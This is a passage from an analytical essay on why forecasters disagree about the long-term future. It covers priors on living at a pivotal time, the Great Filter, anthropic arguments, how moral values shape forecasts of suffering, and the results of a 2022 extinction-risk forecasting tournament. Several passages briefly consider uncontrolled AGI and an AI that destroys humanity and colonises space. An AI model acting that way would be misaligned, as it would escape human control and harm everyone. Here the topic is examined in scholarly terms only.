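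Ord replied in the comments that the choice of prior did most of the work. When possible times stretch indefinitely into the future, he thought, the prior should decline with time instead of staying flat up to an arbitrary end. This applies especially to events such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, which can happen only once. He suggested Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening in each century, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After n centuries without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is

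1/(n + 2)

Ord preferred a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1 and yields 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two formulas give 1 in 2,002 and 1 in 4,002. But he thought it better to measure history in lives than in years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. The coming century therefore counts as roughly a twentieth of history, which raises the probabilities to about 1 in 20 and 1 in 40.

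The next table applies MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 to each of these priors. The comparison is rough because the two men's priors concern slightly different claims.

| Prior | Starting probability | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chance for each of a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Equal chance for each of the first 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
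| Jeffreys, counting centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 2.4% |
| Laplace, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 4.8% |
| Jeffreys, counting lives | 1 in 40 | 72% |
| Laplace, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

MacAskill objected that Ord's formula gives the probability that a pivotal event happens this century, whereas his own claim was that we live at the most influential time. He pointed out that the formula works badly for claims like his. Under it, the first person ever born should be 50% confident of being the strongest person who will ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only three people, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to three quarters rather than one, even though one of them has to be the most influential. He also objected that the answer depends on whether we start counting from the origin of our species, the origin of mammals or the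 Industrial Revolution.

Ord accepted that the rule doesn't suit every superlative. He would use it only where nobody knows how many people there will be, or where an event at one time rules out the same event later. He thought the weaker claim, that the prior should decline, was the important one. He also objected that MacAskill's approach seemed to make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the dangers.

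The rule is also awkward for Ord, because it implies that humanity had only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event. He agreed that this "reflects poorly on the prior", though he didn't think it ruled the prior out. Another participant asked whether such a long wait should lead us to favour priors on which these events are very rare. Ord found the suggestion interesting and conceded that it might weaken his argument that anyone unsure between the two approaches should end up nearer to his.

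In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found a problem in how MacAskill's original calculation handled uncertainty about the future. If there will be N centuries, each has a prior of 1/N of being the most influential. When N is uncertain, the right prior is the average value of 1/N, but MacAskill had used 1 divided by the average value of N, which can be very different. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there will be a million more. The average number of centuries is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of roughly 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining, so the prior must be at least 10%.

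MacAskill had already revised the post in 2020. He stated his prior as 1/n on the condition that civilisation lasts n centuries, and asked only whether we both live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead. Mogensen objects that this changes the question. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who called our time the "hinge of history", meant that humanity's survival was in doubt, whereas MacAskill's revised hypothesis includes its survival. On the other hand, the 10% in the example doesn't require this century to have much influence. The last century is the most influential of those remaining only because no others follow it, even if nobody living in it could have prevented the end.

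MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that influence is probably rising. People in 1600 knew too little to improve the distant future, we know more, and our descendants will know more still. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and says little about whether earlier periods show the same trend. MacAskill's main evidence is therefore that we are more influential than anyone before us, which is the kind of claim he had told us to doubt.

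This dispute matters for colonisation because the time of perils hypothesis implies that we live at an extraordinary moment, in the few dangerous centuries before humanity could fill the galaxy for billions of years. Someone who starts with MacAskill's suspicion of such claims will doubt it, but could still expect colonisation if they thought the decisive period lay far in the future.

### Karnofsky's reply to the suspicion

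Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was suspicious for the same reason for many years, but he came to think that every alternative was strange too. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* compares three positions. Karnofsky's own is that AI has a good chance of causing an explosion of productivity this century, after which spacecraft could begin settling the galaxy. The view he calls conservative is that this will take 500 or even 100,000 years. But a delay of 100,000 years would be too short to see on a timeline of the galaxy's billions of years, so the conservative view still places us just before the galaxy goes from nearly empty to full.

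The sceptic thinks colonisation will never happen. It might be impossible, people might not want it or might block one another, settlements might not last, or humanity might destroy itself first. Aliens might prevent it, or we might be living in a simulation. Karnofsky thinks the combined probability of these possibilities is more than 50%. But he thinks it would be very odd to call them overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology or about the choices people will make over an immense period.

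Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to somebody who gives colonisation a probability of one in a million just because it would make our time special. It is much less help in deciding between Tomasik and Stafforini. Karnofsky's own figure must be below 50%, and a sceptic who puts the probability at 10% is far from certain. Karnofsky also calls two different things "wild". Being alive at the start of a galactic civilisation would be a remarkable coincidence, and being sure that technology has limits would be overconfident. Both are reasons for doubt, but the argument doesn't establish how much doubt each deserves.

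### The silent sky

Many of the Milky Way's stars are billions of years older than the Sun, yet we see no sign that anyone has settled the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson called whatever explains this the *Great Filter*. Going from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that fills a galaxy takes many steps, including the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells and intelligence, and survival after the invention of dangerous technology. At least one of these steps must be very hard, or several must be fairly hard.

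Our chance of colonising the galaxy depends on whether the hard steps are behind us. Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets. In one case, each planet has a 1 in a billion chance of producing a technological civilisation, and such a civilisation has a 50% chance of going on to fill the galaxy. In a second case, those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2 million. The expected number of civilisations that fill the galaxy is 0.5 either way, so an empty sky is equally likely in both cases and can't by itself show which one we are in. But our own chance of filling the galaxy is 50% in the first case and 1 in 2 million in the second.

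Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's *Rare Earth* hypothesis is that simple life may be common but complex life is rare. If that is right, a large part of the filter is behind us. In 2015 Tomasik gave the hypothesis a probability of 50%, while Stafforini gave it 25%. Tomasik also thought colonisation more likely than Stafforini did, as we would expect if the two questions were connected, but neither man says that one answer influenced the other.

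Their disagreement about Rare Earth can explain only part of their gap on colonisation. Even if colonisation were certain when the hypothesis is true and impossible when it is false, their answers on colonisation would have been 50% and 25%, which is half the actual gap in log-odds. Their later changes don't fit the explanation either, because they moved much further apart on Rare Earth but slightly closer on colonisation. Somebody who rejects Rare Earth might also still place the filter behind us, because they think that life almost never begins or that intelligence almost never evolves.

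Karnofsky favours an explanation of this kind, based on a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord. They observed that scientists' uncertainty about how easily life begins spans dozens of orders of magnitude, which a single best guess hides. For example, someone might think it equally likely that one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation and that one in a quadrillion does. For a billion planets, the two possibilities average about 500,000 civilisations, which makes it seem baffling that we see no others. But there is also a 50% chance that we are alone, so seeing none is not very surprising.

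Anthis puts the probability that no aliens or recognisable alien materials exist within 100 light-years of Earth at 64%. This leaves 36% for something alien in a very small part of the galaxy. That is compatible with Rare Earth if he means microbes, but it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the hard steps are behind us if he means civilisations or their probes.

### What follows from our existence

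The anthropic arguments that Tomasik's question about colonisation sets aside can change the answer by many orders of magnitude.

The best known is the *doomsday argument*. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion or 200 trillion births, and both seem equally likely at first. If each of us could equally well have been any of the people who ever live, the chance of having our place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second. Our early position is therefore a thousand times more probable if humanity ends sooner, which lowers the probability of the longer future from 50% to about 0.1%. If humanity settled the galaxy, far more people than that could be born, and the effect would be much greater.

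The argument relies on the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in our reference class. For instance, if the host of a party secretly admires 4 of the 20 guests, each guest should assign a 20% chance to being one of them. MacAskill's prior of 1/n uses the same assumption.

Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), we reason as if we had been picked at random from all *possible* observers, so a world with more people starts with a proportionally higher probability. In the example, this multiplies the odds of the longer future by a thousand, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. But SIA also favours any theory that implies more observers. Bostrom imagines a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two theories, because one implies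 a trillion times as many observers as the other and so must almost certainly be true.

SIA also lowers the probability of colonisation. It gives more weight to worlds where civilisations like ours arise often, and if the sky is still empty in those worlds, something must stop nearly all of them later. If the two cases of the Great Filter seemed equally likely at first, our chance of colonising the galaxy would be about 25%. But civilisations like ours are a million times more common in the second case, so weighting the cases by SIA reduces our chance to about one in a million. The philosopher Katja Grace has argued along these lines that SIA strongly predicts we will never leave the solar system.

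Accepting the same anthropic argument would not by itself widen the gap between Tomasik's and Stafforini's estimates. If both accepted the doomsday argument with its factor of 1,000, their 50% and 10% would become about 0.1% and 0.01%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of nine. But if only one of them accepted it, that person's log-odds would fall by 6.9, about three times the original gap between them. Tomasik told people to leave such arguments out, which kept the arguments from outweighing everything else in their answers.

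The doomsday argument also depends on who counts as an observer. The proposition is about "Earth-originating intelligence", which could be machines with no experiences. If such machines are outside our reference class, the argument gives no reason to doubt that they will fill the galaxy. It is relevant only to whether beings like us will be there in large numbers.

Finnveden set aside the cases in which spreading through space is almost impossible and asked what SIA implies about the rest. He used data on when planets form to estimate how often civilisations arise, assuming that they typically take as long to appear as ours did and spread at 80% of the speed of light. SIA raises the estimate, but nobody has reached our galaxy, which limits how high it can go and leaves a fairly narrow range. On average, other civilisations would already have settled 95% of the reachable universe by the time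 anyone from Earth got there. They would eventually settle about two thirds of the remaining 5% if we didn't.

When he varied his assumptions about travel and planets, that last share stayed between roughly 50% and 80%. The calculation assumes that the Milky Way is still empty, so it is little help in predicting whether we will settle it. It is more useful for judging how much difference our settling space would make, since someone else would otherwise settle most of the space we reached first.

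Finnveden prefers a decision theory in which people keep their original probabilities, rather than adjusting them with SIA, but take into account that every copy of them, on whatever planet, is making the same choice. For someone who cares about total consequences, this theory recommends the same actions as SIA, so two such people could publish very different probabilities and still agree about everything they ought to do.

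Anthis's 69% probability that we live in a simulation could also change a forecast of colonisation. Finnveden expects most simulated civilisations to have a fake sky, because that is cheaper than computing real stars, and the simulators could switch them off at any time. If nobody in a simulation ever colonises a galaxy, the overall probability is

0.31 × the probability if we are not in a simulation

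A person who put that last probability at 50% would have to give an overall probability of 15.5%. This is almost exactly Stafforini's later figure, even though the person might agree with Tomasik about everything that happens in an unsimulated world. Anthis gives no probability for colonisation, so we can't tell whether he would reason this way. The argument also gives a reason for a higher estimate. Somebody has to run the simulations, so people with a high credence in being simulated usually also believe that at least some civilisations survive long enough to build enormous computers.

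### Where argument runs out

MacAskill told Ord that, before their discussion, he would have guessed that he and others differed mainly over the arguments for a time of perils and for a lock-in of values, but the choice of prior turned out to matter more. They could still debate which prior to use, because a prior has implications beyond the question it was chosen for. Its probabilities can fail to add up to one, or it can imply something absurd about the strongest person who will ever live, or make the history of the last 2,000 centuries extremely improbable. Objections like these led MacAskill to restate his prior and Ord to limit where he would apply his.

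People can also argue about the trend in extinction risk by proposing mechanisms that would lower it and checking whether those mechanisms have worked on smaller dangers. Astronomers and biologists can help locate the Great Filter. If they found life on Mars that had begun independently of Earth's, the origin of life would look much easier, and more of the filter would probably lie ahead. Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would greatly change his view, because whatever had stopped others from spreading would probably stop us too.

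The choice between SSA and SIA seems much more basic, because both are rules for interpreting observations and it is hard to see what observation could decide between them. Philosophers compare their implications instead. Some would rather accept the doomsday argument than agree with the presumptuous philosopher, while others prefer the reverse. The general suspicion of claims that our time is special may be nearly as basic. MacAskill felt that adopting a prior that made such claims unremarkable was like pulling a rabbit out of a hat, while Ord found it "fishy" that a prior could nearly rule out extinction next century. Ord compared choosing a prior to choosing axioms. Whether two rational people could keep choosing different priors is a separate question.

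Since Tomasik's proposition excludes anthropic arguments, the gap between his and Stafforini's probabilities for colonisation probably comes more from things they could discuss. Each could start by writing down the chance that humanity or its successors survive to the end of this century, the next one and the tenth. Stafforini has put the first at about 80%. The list they both answered has no question about extinction this century, so Tomasik's figure might be the same.

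## How values enter forecasts of suffering

Tomasik gives 90% of his moral weight to preventing extreme suffering, and Stafforini gives that aim 1%. Tomasik also thinks it much more probable than Stafforini does that colonising space would cause net suffering. A reader who knew only this could easily conclude that their moral views had produced their forecasts.

The two moral figures measure slightly different things. Tomasik pictures his values as parties in a parliament, and his 90% is a share of the seats, or of his time and money. The other 10% goes to happiness, friendship, knowledge and whatever else agents care about. These shares cover only his altruism, and he admits that many of his actual choices are selfish. He believes there are no objective moral facts, so the 90% can't be the probability that a moral theory is true. Stafforini thinks pleasant experiences are objectively good,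 so his 1% is presumably the probability he gives to the theory being correct.

Tomasik and Stafforini disagree about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Tomasik leans towards the view that everyday pains hardly matter and that no amount of pleasure could outweigh an extreme pain, such as being burned alive. Stafforini thinks suffering is exactly as bad as happiness of the same intensity is good.

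### Four ways values can affect a number

Anyone who forecasts how much suffering the future will contain has to make a value judgment about how to weigh the suffering of different creatures. Tomasik treats the badness of an animal's suffering as roughly proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power 2/5. On this scale, a human's suffering counts about 11 times as much as a rat's and 240 times as much as a fruit fly's. He sometimes prefers a higher power. If he used the plain number of neurons, a human's suffering would count about 400 times as much as a rat's and nearly 900,000 times as much as a fruit fly's.

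Suppose a new way of farming would spare a thousand people some suffering but cause comparable suffering in a million flies. If we weight suffering by neuron count raised to the power of 2/5, the flies count as much as about 4,200 people, so the change increases suffering. The change reduces suffering if we weight by neuron count alone, because the flies then count as much as one person. Two people who agree on all the biology could therefore make opposite forecasts because they weight suffering differently.

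Values also influence which futures people study. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering may spend years learning how it could arise, and can then describe many more bad futures than someone who spent those years studying space travel. Even if both judge everything they read fairly, their forecasts may differ because they have read different things.

The same thing can happen when people take a side for other reasons. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* came out of a "red teaming" challenge, in which teams set out to attack a claim. Its authors knew little about the subject at first and committed to the critical side before they started. A reader who just added up their arguments would be counting a one-sided collection. The authors reduced this problem by stating their own credences separately and asking readers not to skip ahead to them.

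Hope or fear can distort an estimate more directly, through what psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. A person who regards a singleton as a dystopia might put its probability too low because the idea is unpleasant, or too high because frightening possibilities are easy to picture. Forecasts can also change values, as when someone who thinks a singleton is inevitable gradually comes to like the idea. When a person both fears and expects an outcome, it is therefore hard to tell which attitude came first.

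People's forecasts about their own side may show wishful thinking. Tomasik gives only a 58% probability that the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, reduces net suffering in the far future, although that is its purpose. He gives 50% for the effective altruism movement. Even if the whole movement were devoted to reducing suffering, he might not go above 60–65%, because the long-run effects of any action are so hard to predict. These estimates don't seem inflated by hope, but they don't prove that hope had no influence, since someone who worries about seeming biased may lower his estimates to compensate.

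A single belief may shape both a person's values and their forecasts. Someone who thinks very simple systems can suffer will expect more suffering in almost any future and have more reason to make suffering a priority. Their ethics and forecasts will then agree even if neither influenced the other.

To see how these possibilities differ, suppose Ruth gives great priority to suffering, then wakes up one morning caring just as much about happiness. If her values were part of the quantity she was forecasting, her number would change as soon as she recalculated it. If they had only guided what she read, it would change slowly as she read about other futures. If fear had distorted her estimate, it should change as the fear faded. If her estimate had come from her theory of mind instead, it would not change.

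### Whether machines outside human control would suffer

In 2015, Tomasik gave a 65% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI, and Stafforini gave 5%, a 35-fold difference in odds. Stafforini's reason is that he expects uncontrolled AGI to cause no suffering at all, and this reason doesn't depend on how bad suffering is. He expects human-controlled AGI to lead to some suffering and much more happiness, so he could consistently prefer human control despite the added suffering.

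An uncontrolled AGI might still fill space with machines that pursue goals. According to Stafforini, Tomasik thinks these machines would resemble ordinary sentient beings closely enough to count as sentient, and the two men disagree about this.

Tomasik judges how conscious a system is mainly by what it does. He gives little weight to what it is made of or how fast it runs, though he might care somewhat more about a huge computer than a tiny one running the same program. He assigns a 69% probability, down from 75%, to *type-A physicalism*, the view that once we have explained everything a brain does, there is nothing left to explain about consciousness. If that is right, no hidden fact about a machine settles whether it "really" suffers, and we can only ask how closely it resembles the creatures we already care about and how much resemblance we require.

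Stafforini calls type-A physicalism "radically subjectivist", because on that view something counts as suffering roughly to the degree that we decide to care about it. He thinks whether a system feels anything is a fact that we could get wrong. He gave type-A physicalism a probability of 25% in 2015 and 10% in 2020. He is somewhat persuaded by the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that consciousness is something beyond the physical world, but he discounts those arguments because physical explanations have succeeded almost everywhere else. About half of his credence in physicalism goes to type-B physicalism, which holds that consciousness is physical but that nobody could deduce it from the other physical facts. On either of the views he prefers, a machine could behave like a suffering animal without feeling anything.

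The two men also disagree about how much each kind of suffering matters. Tomasik gives 30% of his weight to frustrated preferences and 70% to unpleasant experience, while Stafforini gave 1% and 99%. A machine that pursues goals can fail to achieve them whether or not it has experiences, so the case for including such machines is easier to make if frustrated preferences count as suffering.

A rough calculation suggests that a disagreement about sentience could produce the whole gap. Suppose that if the machines can suffer, the claim has a 65% chance of being true, and that if they can't, uncontrolled AGI causes no suffering and the claim is false. A person's credence in the claim is then

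0.65 × the probability that such machines can suffer

Someone certain that these machines can suffer would give Tomasik's 65%, and someone who put the chance at 7.7% would give Stafforini's 5%. In 2015 Stafforini's credence in type-A physicalism was three times that 7.7%, but a person can accept the theory and still doubt that these particular machines could suffer. His forecast can't have depended very closely on his credence in the theory, because by 2020 he had cut that credence by more than half and left the forecast at 5%.

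The word "expected" also matters, because even a small chance that machines can suffer can change the answer. Suppose a human-controlled future would contain 1 unit of suffering, while an uncontrolled one would contain 100 units if its machines can suffer and none if they can't. Someone who thought there was only a 2% chance that machines can suffer would expect 2 units from the uncontrolled future, so human control would bring less expected suffering. To justify a low answer, someone who doubts that machines can suffer would therefore also have to think that uncontrolled AGI would build few machines that might suffer, or that people would build just as many.

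Stafforini can also defend his 5% by pointing to the 2015 wording, under which he was to judge by the beliefs he would hold after ten more years of thought. His answer would be consistent if he expected to be nearly certain by then that the machines feel nothing. Tomasik's latest figure is 52%, which means he is close to undecided.

Stafforini thinks the gap comes from different factual beliefs. On the view he attributes to Tomasik, whether to count a machine's states as suffering is partly a decision about what to care about, so the forecast already depends on values. They disagree about both the answer and whether the question is purely factual.

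### Whether their values explain the other gaps

If values drove the two men's credences, we would expect the largest gaps on propositions about suffering. The table groups 34 of the 35 propositions that both men answered in 2015, leaving out the one on factory farming because Stafforini misread it.

| Subject of the proposition | Number | Median gap in log-odds | As a factor in odds | Largest gap in log-odds |
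| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether something causes or prevents suffering | 8 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 5.49 |
| Other facts and forecasts | 17 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 2.20 |
| Philosophy | 9 | 2.20 | 9.0 | 6.84 |

The median gap between the two men's answers is smallest for questions about suffering. Both gave a 50% probability that growing crops prevents net suffering and a 55% probability that faster technological innovation increases it. They gave 60% and 50% for climate change causing net suffering. They disagreed more about many questions that have no obvious moral content, such as whether the universe is finite and whether a world government will come before AGI. The pattern is stronger in their later answers, where the median gap is 0.16 for suffering and 0.78 for other facts and forecasts.

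The two very large gaps about suffering don't clearly support the simple explanation either, because the colonisation gap comes partly from two readings of "net suffering" and the AGI gap comes from different views of sentience.

Stafforini is more pessimistic than Tomasik about whether the effective altruism movement will reduce suffering in the far future, even though he gives suffering no special priority and Tomasik cares more about preventing it. Stafforini first put the probability at 40% and now gives 35%, while Tomasik has gone from 60% to 50%. Their reasons overlap a good deal. Stafforini expects the movement to add suffering by making a long future more likely, and Tomasik worries about its enthusiasm for filling the cosmos with sentient beings. Tomasik also fears that members who want to maximise happiness may accept serious moral harms to do so, but he thinks many of the movement's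 projects would make such a future less bad.

This test is weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because both men stayed near 50% on six of the eight propositions about suffering. If neither man had much idea what climate change would do to insects or to the far future, there was little opinion for his values to influence. Values might strongly influence a forecast only where someone has a definite opinion.

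Two people are a very small sample, and their 34 pairs of answers are not 34 independent tests, because one belief about consciousness could influence many of them. Tomasik and Stafforini also differ about free will, the nature of time and the objectivity of morals, so a forecast that seemed to match their ethics might match one of those beliefs instead. A proper test would ask several hundred people for their moral weights, their views on sentience and their forecasts. If values still predicted forecasts among people who agreed about sentience, the simple explanation would have much better support.

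### What divides optimists and pessimists about AI

Larger studies have looked at a related question, why people disagree about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) searched 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast for the sources of these disagreements. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI and break the arguments into premises, which could be factual claims, predictions, causal claims, definitions or moral judgments. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared and combined their work. All three agreed at least 75% of the time.

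The models found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Truong and colleagues compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, and the models classified 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs as containing a real disagreement. For each, they looked for the earliest conflict, one that did not depend on any other. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said good design can control how AI behaves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models labelled this a disagreement about fact.

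| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how common the type was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | 36.9% | 28.0% |
| Prediction | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Fact | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Definition | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Moral judgment | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The published shares in the first column add up to slightly more than 100%, but the excess is too little for rounding to have concealed a large moral component. In a smaller set of 39 disagreements about AI and jobs, none had a moral root. Definitions were the root almost five times as often as expected, which fits the evidence that some gaps between forecasters come from wording.

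Many of the disputes about causes depended on whether people can design an AI to behave as they wish or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody can foresee. Evidence could in principle narrow some of these disputes, but Truong and colleagues think it will do much less to narrow others, including those about whether an AI would need to be conscious to be dangerous.

Nearly all the guests plausibly think human extinction would be bad, so the low share of moral disagreements is probably right for this debate. But the method was likely to find few disagreements rooted in morals. People typically argue by predicting what will happen and then judging it, so a search for the earliest conflict will usually stop before it reaches the moral judgment. Speakers also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each argument was coherent. For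 Yampolskiy, they added the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. A model guessing someone's ethics will probably guess something conventional, and so find few conflicts.

Truong and colleagues also mention earlier work in which language models identified the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people, but attributed too many of them to beliefs about causes. The 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 arguments, so a few unusual speakers could affect hundreds of pairs.

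This method would miss two ways that values can affect forecasts. First, when two speakers discussed different aspects of AI risk, the models did not count the pair as a disagreement, although the speakers may have chosen different aspects because their values differ. Second, a transcript cannot reveal motivated reasoning. Someone whose fear has inflated their forecast will still defend it with facts and causes, and will probably believe that these are their reasons. Truong and colleagues were surprised that pessimistic arguments contained a slightly smaller share of moral premises than neutral ones, but this finding is not evidence about why people are pessimists.

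### How the same probabilities support opposite policies

Values matter much more when people decide what to do about a forecast. Suppose Ruth and Omar both think that, if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of an equally large bad one. Call the good future +1, the bad one −1 and an empty universe 0. If Omar gives happiness and suffering equal weight, the expected value of survival is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so he thinks survival is better than an empty universe. If Ruth gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness, the expected value is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so she thinks survival is slightly worse than an empty universe, even though she and Omar agree on the probabilities.

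More generally, if p is the probability of the good future and suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the expected value is

p − w(1 − p)

This is positive when p/(1 − p), the odds of a good future, is greater than w, the weight on suffering.

| Weight on suffering | Probability of a good future needed for a positive value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | over 50% |
| 3 | over 75% |
| 10 | over 90.9% |
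| 100 | over 99.0% |

A tenfold difference in the moral weight given to suffering affects the conclusion as much as a tenfold difference in the odds of it (2.3 in natural log-odds). For someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, even a tiny chance of such suffering makes survival worse than an empty universe.

The 90% in this example is close to a real forecast. Stafforini's later credence in colonisation causing net suffering is 10%, and he takes "net suffering" to mean more suffering than happiness. If good and bad futures were equally large, he could weight suffering up to nine times as heavily as happiness before the expected value of a colonised future fell below zero. With his 2015 credence of 1%, he could have weighted it up to 99 times as heavily. His revision would therefore change the expected value from positive to negative for someone who weighted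 suffering twenty times as heavily as happiness, but it makes little difference to his own conclusion because he weights the two equally.

Ord's 1 in 2 chance that humanity achieves something close to its best possible future can't go into the same formula, because the other half of his probability includes extinction and disappointing but pleasant futures as well as terrible ones. A probability that the future will be "good" isn't enough either, because the expected value also depends on how good it is. If 90% of the probability went to futures barely better than nothing, worth +0.05 each, and 10% to the bad future, worth −1, the expected value would be −0.055 even with equal weights.

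### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

People who work to prevent human extinction usually assume that humanity's future would be good on balance. Effective altruists have argued about this assumption for years. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what would be good.

The main factual argument for optimism is that the agents who shape the future will strongly prefer happiness. Stafforini gives a similar reason for doubting that colonisation will cause net suffering. Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, so the world should improve as people gain more control over it. Past declines in violence, disease and poverty seem to support this.

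Critics reply that much of today's suffering is a by-product of pursuing other goals. Breeding chickens for growth and keeping them in crowded sheds has hurt them, though farmers didn't set out to do so. If future societies use vast numbers of sentient computer programs as workers, developers may select them for performance and give as little thought to how they feel. An optimist can answer that we know almost nothing about how such programs would work, and so have no more reason to expect misery than contentment. The critics think the treatment of chickens is a reason to expect misery. They also fear that a ruthless power might create suffering deliberately to threaten others.

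A second factual dispute is about whether later generations could correct a mistake. Survival seems to keep the choice open, because our descendants could study the question for centuries before deciding whether to spread through space. This option would help least in the futures that critics fear, because indifferent or cruel agents would be making the decision. Careful and compassionate descendants would probably build a good future anyway. Nobody could easily reverse a decision to spread once self-copying spacecraft had left for other stars.

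Those who disagree also have to consider what would happen if humanity died out. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, aliens might arrive, or an AI that had destroyed humanity might colonise space. Suppose there is a 50% chance that, if humanity dies out, someone else takes the space we would have used, and that their future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. If humanity survives, it keeps the others out, and the chances of a good and a bad future are 90% and 10%, as before.

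| | Equal weights | Suffering counts tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value if humanity survives | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Value if humanity dies out | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Gain from survival | +0.7 | +1.6 |

Ruth, with her tenfold weight, now has a stronger reason than Omar to prevent extinction, although she still expects the human future to be slightly worse than nothing. She has reversed her policy because of a factual belief about aliens and AI, and her values are the same as before.

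Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Some people think that creating an additional happy person does no good, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed, while creating a miserable person does harm. On that view, the good future in the first example counts for nothing and the bad one still counts as −1, so survival has an expected value of −0.1 compared with an empty universe. Ruth reached the same result by a different moral argument, and an argument that persuaded her to weigh suffering and happiness equally might not persuade someone who holds this view. People also disagree about where a life stops being worth living, which affects whether they consider a future full of dull but painless lives good or bad.

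Questions about sentience can't be classed so neatly as matters of fact or of values. If a society runs on computer programs that might suffer, Stafforini would treat whether they do as a question of fact, while someone with the view he attributes to Tomasik would partly be deciding what to care about.

A person who considers the human future bad on average doesn't have to favour extinction and can instead try to improve that future, for instance by encouraging concern for animals and digital minds or by helping rival powers avoid carrying out threats. Omar has reason to support much of that work too, since it would make a good future more likely by his standards.

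People who share the same forecasts and the same view of what is good might still disagree, because they can differ about how much risk to accept. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that consequentialists should give worse outcomes more weight than they get in an expected value calculation, and that some rules of this kind recommend hastening extinction.

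A simple cautious rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of its probability. If a good future is worth +1, a bad one −1 and an empty universe 0, then at a 90% probability of a good future the rule values survival at −1 + 2 × 0.81 = +0.62. Survival is therefore better than an empty universe, as it is under expected value. At 70%, the expected value is still +0.4, but the cautious rule gives −1 + 2 × 0.49 = −0.02. Two people could both say 70%, weigh happiness and suffering equally and expect nobody to replace us, and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is worth the risk, because only one of them uses the cautious rule.

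## What happened when people who disagreed worked together

People who publish different probabilities for the far future seldom have to defend them to one another at length. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged for some forecasters to do so in 2022 and 2023. Both times, the two sides disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start, but their answers to more detailed questions revealed a good deal about why.

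### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. The 169 participants completed four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022. According to the recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists would work in teams and write explanations to persuade others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that the incentives rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's answers.

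The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was largest for AI. The table gives the median probabilities of extinction from AI by three dates.

| Event caused by AI | Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
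| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The superforecasters' and experts' probabilities are proportionally closer for later deadlines. Some of the superforecasters' probabilities are too small to take literally, but their probability of extinction rises about thirteenfold from the 2050 deadline to the 2100 deadline, while the experts' nearly triples. We would expect this if the two groups disagreed partly about when AI will become dangerous.

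The participants still disagreed after four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners, because some theorems predict that such reasoners should converge. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. But people who sincerely expect the danger to come late would make the same forecasts. The strongest believers also overestimated how worried other forecasters were about long-range AI risk, which is harder to explain by a sincere expectation of late danger.

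### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

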